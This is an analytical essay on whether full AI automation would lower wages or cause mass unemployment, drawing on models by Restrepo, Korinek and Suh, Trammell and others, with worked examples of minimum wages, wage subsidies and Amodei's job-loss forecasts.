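The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this part of the economy the "relational sector". It includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, performers and clergy. In the United States, education, care, hospitality and similar local services already employ nearly 50 million people. Imas expects spending on them to grow as automation makes other things cheap. Similarly, as farming became more productive, its share of American workers fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to under 2 percent,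 and people spent more of their income on manufactured goods and then on services.

Spending patterns today fit this prediction. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Starbucks tried running its cafes with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

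Imas also describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21 percent to the value of one made by AI. This suggests that people see AI's work as something anyone could reproduce. The experiment is weak evidence about whether patients would pay more for a human nurse, since few people choose a nurse for exclusivity.

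Musicians have competed with machines for more than a century. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay from an American think tank, points out that the phonograph and the self-playing piano both existed by 1895. More than 200,000 people in the United States now work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850. But one reader replied that the number of musicians had grown about two and a half times since 1900, while the population had grown more than four and a half times. Musicians are therefore only a little over half as common as they were in 1900.

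Strong demand doesn't always create many jobs, either. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) reports that a record 159 million fans attended shows by the concert company Live Nation in 2025. But one band can play to tens of thousands of people at once, which a nurse or a masseur can't do.

Trammell makes a broader objection in a comment on Imas's essay. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then. Yet people still spend almost none of their income on performers, because inventors keep giving them new things to buy. AI would speed up these inventions.

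Imas replies that care and education are much larger than the performing arts, and that he claims only that the sector will remain substantial. He accepts that workers' share of total income may fall. Both views could be right. If the economy grew twentyfold while the share spent on human services fell from 30 to 5 percent, spending on them would still more than triple. Workers' share of income would suffer, but there could still be a great deal of work, which is all premise 2 requires.

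The preference for human workers might weaken. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He asks who would still insist on a human therapist, and whether parents would deny a sick child better medical care because a machine provided it.

In the massage example, clients might be equally happy with a machine that spent five times as long on each massage. The longer massage would cost $15, so the person could no longer charge $23. Restrepo accepts that using so much compute may not be worthwhile, and that hospitality and live performance may stay with people for this reason. Even then, these workers' pay couldn't exceed the cost of the compute needed to replace them.

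Trammell's argument is most convincing where customers mainly want a result, such as a correct diagnosis. It is weaker where people care who does the work. Parents go to a school play to see their own child, and a congregation may want a priest who shares its faith, but no amount of compute can turn a machine into either. Laws can also reserve work such as judging court cases for people, but Trammell expects these protections to be temporary because political systems run by AI could become more efficient and outcompete the others.

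Many workers have nothing of this kind to sell. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* notes that yoga classes have survived workout videos, but nobody buys socks to feel connected to the person who made them. Once robots can make socks more cheaply, they will take the whole market. Textile factories have been the first step out of poverty for almost every country that has industrialised, and workers who lose those jobs can't sell in-person services such as massage to customers on another continent.

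## What wages would be under full automation

The argument's third premise is that the work left to people might pay badly. This could mean that wages are lower than they are now, too low to live on, or low only relative to the economy's total output. Nearly every model of full automation predicts that wages would be low relative to output. The models differ on whether wages would fall in absolute terms, because they rest on different assumptions about how closely machines can replace people, how fast compute grows, and whether land and energy run short.

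### Why compute would set the wage

Restrepo assumes that AGI exists, so some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, including physical work through robots. He also assumes that compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

He then divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work is essential, such as producing food and energy or maintaining infrastructure, and machines eventually take part in it. "Supplementary" work includes crafts, hospitality and customer support. The amount of it can stay fixed without limiting the rest of the economy, so some of it may remain exclusively human.

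In a made-up economy, 1,000 workers produce only home repairs, each worth $40. A repair takes a person an hour of diagnosis and an hour of work with tools. Without machines, the workers complete 500 repairs an hour, and each earns $20 an hour.

Then 900 machines become able to diagnose a fault in six minutes each. All the workers switch to fixing faults, and the economy completes 1,000 repairs an hour. The machines could diagnose nine times as many faults as people can fix, so competition drives the price of machine time to zero. But an extra worker would add one repair an hour, so pay rises to $40.

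Finally, the machines learn to use tools, and they need only six minutes for that part of the repair too. An hour of machine time now produces five complete repairs, worth $200. An hour of human work saves six minutes of machine time, so it is worth $20. Output rises to 5,000 repairs an hour, but pay falls by half.

Before this last step, production needed both people and machines, and more machines could make each worker more valuable. Afterwards, output is the sum of what people and machines each contribute. If *Q* is the number of machine-hours available each hour, hourly output is $200 × (*Q* + 100), where 100 is the number of machine-hours that the 1,000 workers save. Labour's share of output is 100/(*Q* + 100).

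| Machine-hours available each hour (*Q*) | Output per hour | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | $20 | 50% |
| 900 | $200,000 | $20 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $2,000,000 | $20 | 1% |

The wage stays the same in every row. Workers don't get poorer as machines multiply, but nearly all the growth goes to whoever receives the income from compute.

In Restrepo's full model, people differ in skill, and each earns the value of the compute needed for the most demanding task they can do. If a machine takes half an hour to match an hour of someone's best work, that person earns $100 in the repair economy. The same limit on pay applies to supplementary work that only people do.

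The repair workers end up earning $20, the same as before there were any machines. This fits Restrepo's argument from the previous section that workers as a group could always go back to producing without AGI. But he compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. In *Discussion*, a published commentary on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and that moving from there to full automation might not benefit workers. In the repair economy, that move cuts pay from $40 to $20. Thompson et al. add that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the tasks that required the most expertise.

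Whether pay falls suddenly depends on what holds automation back. The repair economy had plenty of machines and lacked only the software for the second task, so pay dropped as soon as that software arrived. Restrepo shows that when software is the constraint, automating the last task a group of workers can do always cuts their pay. If the software comes first and compute is scarce, total pay rises gradually, although some groups' pay falls temporarily as machines take over their simpler tasks.

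### How fast compute might grow

The labour share in the table falls from 50 to 1 percent as machine time grows 99-fold. The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) helps estimate how long that could take. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips could run about 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026, and this capacity has doubled roughly every ten months. At that pace, 99-fold growth takes about five and a half years. Matching the world's workforce of more than 3 billion would take about seven years from early 2026. Physical work would take longer, because it also requires robots.

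Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing so fast. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. If compute in the repair economy stopped growing at 900 machine-hours, workers would keep 10 percent of output indefinitely.

However, better algorithms can make up for slower chips. By Thompson and colleagues' own figures, more efficient algorithms improved language models from 2014 to 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. The cost of AI performance has also fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023, which suggests that slower chips alone won't keep machines scarce.

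Machines could also raise wages by doing research. In a second version of Restrepo's model, compute both produces goods and improves technology, and better technology makes people and machines more productive by the same proportion. If research halved the time that people and machines needed for a repair, repair workers' pay would double.

The size of this effect depends on how much harder new ideas become to find. With an estimate that Trammell and Korinek report, Restrepo's formulas imply that if compute grew by 30 percent a year, output would grow by 40 percent and wages by 10 percent. Labour's share would still shrink towards zero, but pay would double about every seven years. This hopeful result requires research to help people as much as it helps machines, but AI companies have much more reason to improve machines.

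### Why pay could rise before it falls

In the repair economy, pay doubled when machines could do half of the work and fell back when they could do all of it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds a similar pattern in a model with many tasks, which machines learn in order of difficulty. All the tasks are necessary, so a shortage of one makes the others less useful.

In this model, automation affects pay in two ways. The productivity effect raises pay because the economy produces more, which increases demand for the work that only people can do. The displacement effect lowers pay because people leave the automated tasks and crowd into those that remain. The productivity effect is larger at first, but the displacement effect grows as fewer tasks remain, and eventually pay starts to fall.

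The wage stops falling when labour is no longer scarce. Suppose a unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as a unit of labour, and the economy has *K* units of capital and *L* of labour. Labour stops being scarce once machines can do a fraction *K*/(*K* + *L*) of all tasks. Beyond that point there are more workers than the human-only tasks require, so some do automated tasks alongside machines, and every worker's wage equals the rental price of a unit of capital.

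In one of Korinek and Suh's two cases, there is as much capital as labour. By their formula, wages peak about 46 percent above their starting level when machines can do 29 percent of tasks, and fall back to where they started when machines can do half. Full automation only doubles output, because there are few machines to do the work.

The other case has ten times as much capital as labour, and tasks that are harder to substitute for one another. Pay rises to nearly seven times its starting level by the time machines can do about four fifths of tasks. It then falls by about 85 percent, returning to its starting level when machines can do ten elevenths of tasks. Output ends up 11 times as high as with no automation.

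A long period of rising wages is therefore poor evidence that automation will keep raising them. In the second case, a worker looking back when machines could do 80 percent of tasks would have seen only rising wages.

More investment can postpone the fall in wages. As owners build more machines, labour stays scarce relative to capital until machines can do a larger share of tasks. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it.

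If machines learn 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages grow at roughly the pace of the past century. If they learn every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If they take five years, the collapse comes after about three. If machines learn many tasks quickly but some remain out of reach, wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

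Their formulas also imply that, with the values used in these simulations, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines learn 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 percent a year, wages eventually fall to the level of the machines' earnings and stay there. The exact thresholds mean little, since the same values imply growth of up to 18 percent a year, but they show that whether automation raises or lowers wages can depend on its speed.

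If machines can do every task, no amount of saving prevents wages from falling in this model. Society could still reserve some work for people, such as judging or the priesthood. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep labour scarce and wages growing.

### How long a fall could last

*Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) estimates how many years workers might wait for their pay to recover. In the model, robots replace people, while ordinary capital, such as buildings and conventional equipment, makes both people and robots more productive. Workers in the model spend everything they earn, so only the owners of capital invest.

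The results depend mainly on the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers. An elasticity of 2.5 means that if robots become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, employers use about 2.5 percent more robots per worker. Berg and colleagues knew of no direct statistical estimates of this elasticity, so they tried values of 2.5 and above.

With an elasticity of 2.5 and robots that gradually become three times as productive, real wages take 20 years to return to their starting level. At first, investors put money into robots instead of the buildings and equipment that people work with, so the stock of this ordinary capital shrinks by 4 percent in five years. Later, the robots make ordinary capital more profitable, investment in it recovers, and demand for workers rises. In the long run, wages are 24 percent higher, but output is 71 percent higher and labour's share has dropped from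 61 to 44 percent.

Wages recover no sooner in a second version of the model, where people keep some tasks to themselves, as optimists often predict, and can move freely into them. With an elasticity of 2.5, pay falls by about 5 percent at worst and takes 27 years to recover. With an elasticity of 5, it falls by about 21 percent and takes 38 years. Changing the other assumptions gives recovery times of 12 to 51 years, except in a few cases where wages never fall.

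Wages take longer to recover the closer robots come to being perfect substitutes for people. In one simulation with an elasticity of substitution of 10, recovery takes 142 years, although the eventual gain is also larger. If robots are perfect substitutes, wages never recover.

Two more recent papers show why a lower labour share need not mean lower pay. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces labour's share once the elasticity exceeds 1, but reduces the wage only once it exceeds about 3. Between those values, workers earn more while their share shrinks. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would now raise average pay while reducing labour's share, though wages could still fall in some sectors. Neither result is much of a guide to wages under full automation, which could push the elasticity far above 3.

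### Whether machines would be perfect substitutes

Trammell (2025) explains in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* why wages could rise even though labour's share of output would fall. Wages equal output per worker multiplied by labour's share. Output would rise greatly, but theory alone doesn't determine whether that would outweigh the fall in labour's share.

One of his examples is an economy in which machines can produce everything people want without human help, but human work still complements them a little. Output is (√*K* + √*L*)², where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. If there is as much capital as labour, the wage is 2 and labour gets half of output. If capital grows ten-thousandfold, the wage rises to 101, but labour gets only 1 percent of output, almost exactly as in the last row of the table for the repair economy.

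In this example, the economy can run without people, but machine work isn't an exact substitute for human work. This small difference becomes very valuable when machines are abundant. The repair economy has no such difference, because a repair is the same whether a person or a machine does it.

Robotic supremacy is closer to the repair economy. If machines can do every task more cheaply, owners can use them for whatever people do best, so wages can't exceed the cost of using a machine instead. The exception is work that customers want a person to do. Trammell's rising wage therefore reasonably describes the pay of nurses or performers whose clients insist on a human, but not that of most accountants or bricklayers.

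Even if robots were perfect substitutes for workers, wages wouldn't have to be very low, because people would still use tools. Trammell compares robots to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population. If investors build enough new workplaces and equipment for everyone, wages need not change.

Under full automation, wages depend on the cost of robots relative to the equipment that workers use. The cheaper robots are, the more of them investors build, and the less equipment each worker, human or robot, has. If equipment accounts for a third of production costs, an eightfold fall in the cost of robots relative to equipment halves the wage. In the model of Berg and colleagues, which follows the same logic, a 10 percent rise in robot productivity lowers the wage by about 3.5 percent in the long run if robots are perfect substitutes for human workers.

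Trammell rejects Korinek and Suh's estimate of how low wages would settle because economists can't separately observe how productive people are and how much their work matters to total output. Different combinations of the two fit today's data equally well but imply quite different wages once machines can do everything. Trammell and Korinek repeat the objection in their joint survey, so Korinek appears to accept it. The rise and fall of wages in the model is still a real possibility, but the 85 percent drop is only an illustration.

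### Simon's condition for workers to gain

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1965 that better technology raises wages as long as the interest rate stays constant. Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets out his proof, which the economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning later rediscovered in a more general form.

Competition ensures that the price of a product just covers the cost of labour and capital. Suppose $100 of output takes five hours of work and $50 of capital, which wears out in the process. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the capital costs $55. This leaves $45 for the five hours of work, or $9 an hour.

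A new method needs only two hours of work but $70 of capital. At the same interest rate, the capital costs $77 and leaves $23 for wages, so the wage rises to $11.50 an hour. Workers gain even though the method uses less than half as much labour. But if so many firms want capital that the interest rate rises to 20 percent, the capital costs $84, which leaves $16 for wages, and the wage falls to $8 an hour.

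Simon's condition therefore requires the supply of capital to expand easily. IZA World of Labor similarly states that workers gain if the supply of labour responds less to its price than the supply of capital does to its own. This fits history well, since the return on capital has been roughly constant over the long run while the amount of capital has grown enormously and real wages have risen.

Full automation could break the condition. Suppose someone invents a third method, which turns $80 of machines into $100 of output with no human work. Owners can now earn 25 percent without hiring anybody, so they won't lend to an employer for less. At that rate, the capital for the original method costs $62.50, which leaves $7.50 an hour for workers. The newer method would leave only $6.25. More saving doesn't bring the interest rate back down, because owners can always build more machines that earn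 the same 25 percent.

Trammell and Korinek call this kind of progress "labor-depleting", because capital moves away from uses that make people more productive. In their example, capital accounts for a third of costs in the work that people still do. If machines that work without people become four times as productive, the wage halves. To keep wages from falling, the technology that helps people must improve at least half as fast as the technology that works without them. Krugman describes a milder version of the same problem when he complains that data centres absorb investment that would otherwise employ people.

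### The odds of wages below subsistence

In the Epoch AI essay described earlier, Matthew Barnett guessed in January 2025 that the worst outcome, human wages falling below subsistence, had about a 1 in 3 chance of happening within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The two forecasts are based on different shortages.

Over 20 years, the danger to wages is the shortage of factories and equipment described earlier. Physical capital is slower to expand than the world's computing capacity, which doubles every few years. Doubling the American railway network, for example, would be a huge undertaking.

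Suppose wages make up 60 percent of income in the standard production function that Barnett uses. If AGI multiplies the supply of labour by ten and the amount of capital stays the same, wages fall by 60 percent. The office cleaner described earlier, who earns $18 an hour and needs $8 to live on, would then earn about $7. If capital also grew fivefold, the cleaner would earn nearly $14. If it grew tenfold, the cleaner would still earn $18.

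Barnett accepts that AGI would also help build factories. He allows in his odds for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer human workers.

Over 100 years, the danger is the shortage of land and energy described in the previous section. Innovation can't offset it forever, because productivity can't keep growing forever. Even 1 percent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on limited land kept most people close to subsistence, and wages stopped falling when hunger reduced the number of workers. AGI workers don't need food, so their wages could fall to the cost of their energy, which may be less than the cost of a person's food.

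Trammell agrees that wages fall if machines substitute perfectly for people and a scarce resource makes each additional worker less productive. He doubts that resources are scarce enough for this to matter much yet. Less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources, according to Trammell and Korinek, and sunlight delivers energy to the Earth more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

If resources kept a constant 5 percent share of income, the combined stock of workers and machines would have to grow a millionfold to halve wages, even with no improvement in technology. At 20 percent growth a year, that would take about 76 years. If the share were 20 percent, the stock would have to grow only 32-fold, which would take 19 years at the same rate. The share could well rise, because a resource that nothing can replace becomes more valuable as everything else becomes plentiful.

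Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier result when a resource in fixed supply receives 10 percent of income. Even if machines learn only 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The resource lowers the return on new machines, so owners stop adding to them, and automation outpaces investment. The simulation leaves out technological progress other than automation, though such progress has made resources go further in the past.

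Trammell and Barnett disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In a comment to Barnett, Trammell wrote that he might be more pessimistic about wages than Barnett, because capital could move away from uses that help people even if resources stayed plentiful.

Barnett's forecast of a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years still looks too high. It runs to 2045, only five years after Erdil's median date for full automation. If full automation has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2045, the forecast implies that wages would fall below subsistence in more than half of the cases where it arrives, usually within a few years. That is hard to reconcile with Barnett's own view that innovation would support wages for many years after AGI. Such a fast fall would probably require AGI workers to multiply far faster than the factories and equipment they use.

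The 100-year forecast is easier to defend, because a century of fast growth could make land and energy scarce. But it also holds only if people's productivity doesn't rise enough to make up for the shortage. Before then, real wages similar to today's, in an economy many times richer, are at least as plausible as wages too low to live on.

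## When low wages turn into joblessness

When machines reduce the demand for workers, people keep their jobs but earn less, unless something holds wages up and employers cut jobs instead. The argument's second premise, that people can find work at some wage, assumes that wages can fall as far as necessary. Those who fear mass unemployment more than inequality can therefore accept the models in the previous section. They need only show that wages in real economies stop falling before employers want to hire everyone.

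### A $9 wage under a $12 minimum

Suppose 1,000 people in a town pack boxes for $20 an hour. Machines then take over much of the packing, and employers would keep everyone only if the wage fell to $9, but the legal minimum is $12. Some packers are still worth $12 an hour to employers because they handle fragile goods that the machines break. If employers cut 100 jobs for each dollar the wage is above $9, they keep 700 people at $12 and dismiss 300.

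Later, better machines can pack anything, and replacing an hour of any packer's work costs $9. No employer will then pay a packer $12 an hour, so the other 700 lose their jobs too.

| Situation | Jobs | Hourly pay | Total pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 1,000 | $20 | $20,000 |
| Either kind of machine, no minimum wage | 1,000 | $9 | $9,000 |
| Early machines, $12 minimum | 700 | $12 | $8,400 |
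| Better machines, $12 minimum | 0 | none | $0 |

Without a minimum wage, everyone in the town has a job but pay has fallen by 55 percent, as expected from the inequality argument. With early machines and a $12 minimum, most packers earn more than $9, but 300 earn nothing. The minimum protects nobody against the better machines, which are closest to robotic supremacy. Even a minimum of $9.50 would eliminate all 1,000 jobs.

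Joblessness also costs the government more than low wages do. Raising the packers' income from $9 to $20 an hour would cost a total of $11,000 an hour if they are working, while providing the same income if they have no work would cost $20,000.

The packers stay unemployed only if they can't find other work at $12 or more. Mass unemployment would therefore require demand for workers to fall in most occupations at about the same time.

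### What stops wages from falling

A legal minimum is one of several floors under wages. The lowest is the cost of staying alive, which was $8 an hour for the office cleaner described earlier. Below that level, low pay differs little from joblessness. Barnett points out in an essay for Epoch AI that anyone can have a job if they will accept an arbitrarily low wage, or none. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. But someone with such an income has little reason to work for $3 an hour, especially if they must pay for travel or childcare.

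Unlike the other floors, the legal minimum also stops people who would willingly work for less. But it generally doesn't cover the self-employed, so some packers could still sell their services directly for $9. The law would then push them into insecure work instead of unemployment.

Benefits raise the reservation wage. If a packer receives the equivalent of $10 an hour in benefits and loses all of it by taking a job, a $9 job makes them poorer. Abolishing the minimum wage wouldn't bring that packer back to work.

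In practice, this effect can be small. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, the AI company Anthropic (2026) cites American research finding that longer unemployment benefits during the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work. But the benefits were temporary, and many recipients could hope for a job much like their old one. People who expect to earn $9 for the rest of their lives may respond differently.

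The last wage floor is employers' reluctance to cut the pay of existing staff. For *Why Wages Don't Fall during a Recession* (1999), the economist Truman Bewley interviewed more than 300 managers, union officials and others in the north-eastern United States during the slump of the early 1990s. He reported that managers avoided pay cuts mainly because they feared damaging morale. Many preferred layoffs because the workers who resented them would no longer be at the firm.

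Inflation slowly lowers wage floors. If prices rise by 3 percent a year and the packers' pay stays at $20, its real value falls to $9 in 27 years. A minimum wage left at $12 falls to the same real value in about ten years. These two floors would therefore cause little lasting unemployment if machines improved over several decades, but a great deal if they improved within a few years.

### What happened to working horses

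Horses are the usual example of workers whom machines replaced for good. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark writes that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. Railways had taken over long-distance transport decades earlier, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled carts over short distances. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over that work, and by 1924 fewer than two million horses remained. Clark points out that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

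Comparative advantage didn't help the horses, because their owners kept them only if their work covered the cost. The long rise before the fall resembles Korinek and Suh's model, in which automation raises wages until machines can do most of the work.

People differ from horses in ways that affect their income more than their chances of a job. Unlike horses, whose earnings went to their owners, people can own houses, pensions or shares in the companies that make the machines. They can also vote for governments that tax the gains from automation and share them out. So the analogy is a reasonable warning about the demand for labour, but a poor guide to whether people would go hungry.

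But the protection that votes give might weaken. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracy depends partly on the economy needing the population as a whole. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* (2025) compares the danger to the "resource curse" in oil-rich states, whose governments can stay in power without investing in their people. A government that taxed machines might also have little need for its citizens.

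Pensioners are an encouraging counterexample, because most do no paid work, yet in many democracies they have protected their incomes by voting. But most of them worked for decades first, and voters may be less generous to 30-year-olds who have never had a job. The economist Edwards doubts that AI will cause mass joblessness, but told the technology newsletter Platformer that the United States is badly prepared for it and has chosen not to help many people who are already out of work.

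### People who stop looking for work

The unemployment rate would miss much of this joblessness because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Economists for Inclusive Prosperity reports that the share of American men of prime working age who were in the labour force fell from 98 percent after the Second World War to 89 percent by 2019. If 4 percent of those still in the labour force were unemployed, also counting the men behind that nine-point drop as unemployed would raise the rate to about 13 percent.

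Some of these men left because they were ill, studying or caring for relatives, not because machines had reduced the demand for their work. But a long fall in demand could produce much the same statistics, with modest unemployment and fewer people in the labour force each decade.

Anthropic's framework uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger for government action, which is a weakness because the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Anthropic proposes one set of measures at about 5 percent unemployment, stronger ones at about 10 percent, and much larger income support if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. It also recommends watching labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share. If discouraged workers give up their search fast enough, unemployment might never reach 10 percent, however many people have no job. The share of adults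 in work would be a safer trigger, provided officials adjusted it for ageing and study.

### Why the speed of change matters

Machines can cause mass unemployment even if every displaced worker eventually finds another job. If they displace a steady share of workers each year, unemployment rises by roughly that share multiplied by the number of years it takes to find a new job. If 2 percent of workers lose their jobs each year and need six months to find another, unemployment rises by about one percentage point. With 10 percent and 18 months, it rises by about 15 points.

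Faster automation can increase both numbers. Fewer displaced workers can move to a similar job, so more have to retrain or relocate. New companies need time to find customers before they can hire. According to Anthropic, about 24 percent of American workers hold a licence or certificate, so changing occupation can mean having to get a new one. Government help can also be slow. During the pandemic, many American states took months to deliver emergency extensions of unemployment benefits.

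Americans moved out of farming gradually. Amodei notes that 90 percent of them lived on farms 250 years ago, compared with a low single-digit percentage now. Much of that change happened as farmers' children took other jobs, which is not a way for a lawyer who loses a job at 45 to adjust.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise the main objection, which is that companies adopt new technology slowly. Amodei agrees that some will take years, but expects start-ups either to help established firms use AI or to take their customers. He may be right about software and finance, but slow adoption is more likely in hospitals and schools, where regulators and public budgets limit new competitors.

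### Ford, Susskind and Amodei on mass unemployment

Martin Ford, a futurist, predicted in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that new industries would "rarely, if ever, be highly labor-intensive", so they wouldn't replace the jobs that machines took. He doubted that education would solve the problem, because the job market is a pyramid with little room at the top. He also feared that the consumer economy would collapse once too few people had wages to spend, and recommended a guaranteed basic income.

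The economist Robin Hanson replied that demographics, regulation and changes in workers' values could also explain the labour market trends that worried Ford. Ford's prediction that spending will collapse is the weakest part of his case. When a machine saves an employer $11 an hour, the money goes to owners as profit or to customers through lower prices, and they can spend or invest it. Rich owners may save more of it than workers would have, which could cause a slump, but central banks and governments have ways to support spending.

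The economist Daniel Susskind makes a more careful case in *A World Without Work* (2020). He expects some work to remain, but not enough for everyone, and he distinguishes two stages. In the first, jobs exist but people can't or won't take them, because they lack the skills, live in the wrong place or don't see the work as suitable for someone like them. In the second, there are too few jobs even for people who could do them.

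Susskind also answers the common charge that such forecasts commit the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistake of thinking there is a fixed amount of work. He agrees that the amount of work will grow, but argues that it is also a mistake to assume people will do the new work, since machines may do that better too.

Susskind's argument is a strong reply to anyone who relies only on history, but it is weaker against the argument from comparative advantage. It leads to permanent unemployment only if there is a floor under wages, or if the hiring costs described earlier make a person not worth employing at all.

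Amodei makes a similar case to Susskind's, with more emphasis on what is special about AI. Apart from its speed, he gives three reasons for expecting it to be worse for workers than earlier technologies:

- AI covers most mental abilities. Junior jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar skills, so a graduate shut out of one could once have tried another. AI may disrupt all three together, and do the new jobs too.
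- AI is advancing from less able to more able workers. Retraining can give people new skills, but can't easily change their general ability.
- AI companies quickly fix weaknesses. People often keep the part of a job that a machine can't do, but developers can collect examples of that part and train the next model on them.

Amodei fears that people with lower intellectual ability could form an "underclass" who are unemployed or on very low wages. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, places Korinek with Amodei among "the alarmed", who expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade. In Korinek and Suh's model, however, wages fall but everyone stays in work.

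### What Amodei predicted and what he says now

In May 2025, Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

These numbers imply that few of the displaced would quickly find other work. Suppose that out of every 100 people in the labour force, 4 are unemployed and 12 have entry-level white-collar jobs. If half of the 12 lose their jobs and keep looking without success, unemployment reaches 10 percent. For it to reach 20 percent, 16 people would have to lose their jobs, which is more than the whole entry-level group, so many other workers would have to lose theirs too.

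In January 2026, Amodei repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs, but agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. He was more hopeful in May, according to Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026). If AI automates 90 percent of a job, Amodei said, people can concentrate on the other 10 percent and produce about ten times as much. He related this to the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century British economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. In the same way, cheaper legal work might increase the demand for lawyers.

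Amodei had made the same point about the 10 percent in January, though Lichtenberg presents this as a change of position. Amodei described it then as a stage that farming went through before machines did nearly everything. In May he also warned that AI's unusual speed could cause "big disruption".

Amodei's next essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), calls lasting, large-scale job loss "a decent possibility" and suggests it may be an intrinsic property of AI. In November, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026) again reported his warning about entry-level jobs.

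Amodei's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, says in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026) that he doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027. American unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, so the earliest version of Amodei's forecast, a crisis within one year, was wrong. The five-year version runs until May 2030 and would require unemployment to more than double in under four years. That is possible in a severe recession but would be a sharp break from the trend so far.

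### Remedies

Raising the **minimum wage** to remedy low pay can make joblessness worse. In the town with early machines, raising it from $12 to $15 would give 400 packers a raise and put the other 300 out of work. Minimum wages work better where employers pay people less than their work is worth. If a packer produces $14 of value an hour but can't find another job, an employer might pay only $9. A $12 minimum then raises the packer's pay, and the employer still gains $2 an hour by keeping them.

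Several studies suggest that higher minimum wages encourage automation. *People Versus Machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) used American data from 1980 to 2015 and found that raising the minimum wage reduces the share of automatable jobs held by low-skilled workers. Some of these workers ended up with worse jobs or none, and older workers in manufacturing did especially badly, while higher-skilled workers may have gained. Each extra dollar reduced the share by an estimated 0.43 percentage points, which Mother Jones' *New Study Suggests Minimum Wage Increases Have Small Effect on Blue-Collar Jobs* considers small.

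*Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied American manufacturers from 1992 to 2021, including similar firms on opposite sides of state borders. A 10 percent rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8 percent. This is a relative increase, so if 50 factories in 1,000 would have adopted robots without the rise, about 54 would with it. Fortune (2026) reports that the result held after the researchers allowed for differences in firms' size, age and industry.

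When Turkey raised its minimum wage by a third in 2016, larger manufacturers became more likely to import robots, but there was no clear effect for firms as a whole. That would fit with small firms being unable to afford robots. These effects are modest, but they date from when machines could replace only some workers. As machines become cheaper and more capable, the same minimum wage could eliminate many more jobs.

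A **wage subsidy** paid to employers avoids this problem. In the packing town, a subsidy of $3 an hour would let employers pay $12 while spending only $9 of their own money, which could save all 1,000 jobs for $3,000 an hour. If the cost of using a machine then fell to $3, the subsidy would have to rise to $9. Subsidies therefore become more expensive as machines improve, although a richer economy could afford more of them. Korinek's article for Economists for Inclusive Prosperity adds that making low-skilled workers cheaper to employ would also give inventors less reason to replace them.

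The evidence on subsidies is mildly encouraging. Paycheck Plus, an experiment in New York, offered low-income single adults without dependent children up to $2,000 a year if they worked, and raised their employment by about two percentage points. Anthropic proposes tax credits for companies that keep workers and move them into substantially different roles. It notes that such incentives can preserve jobs during a shock, but can also keep unproductive firms in business and attract fraud.

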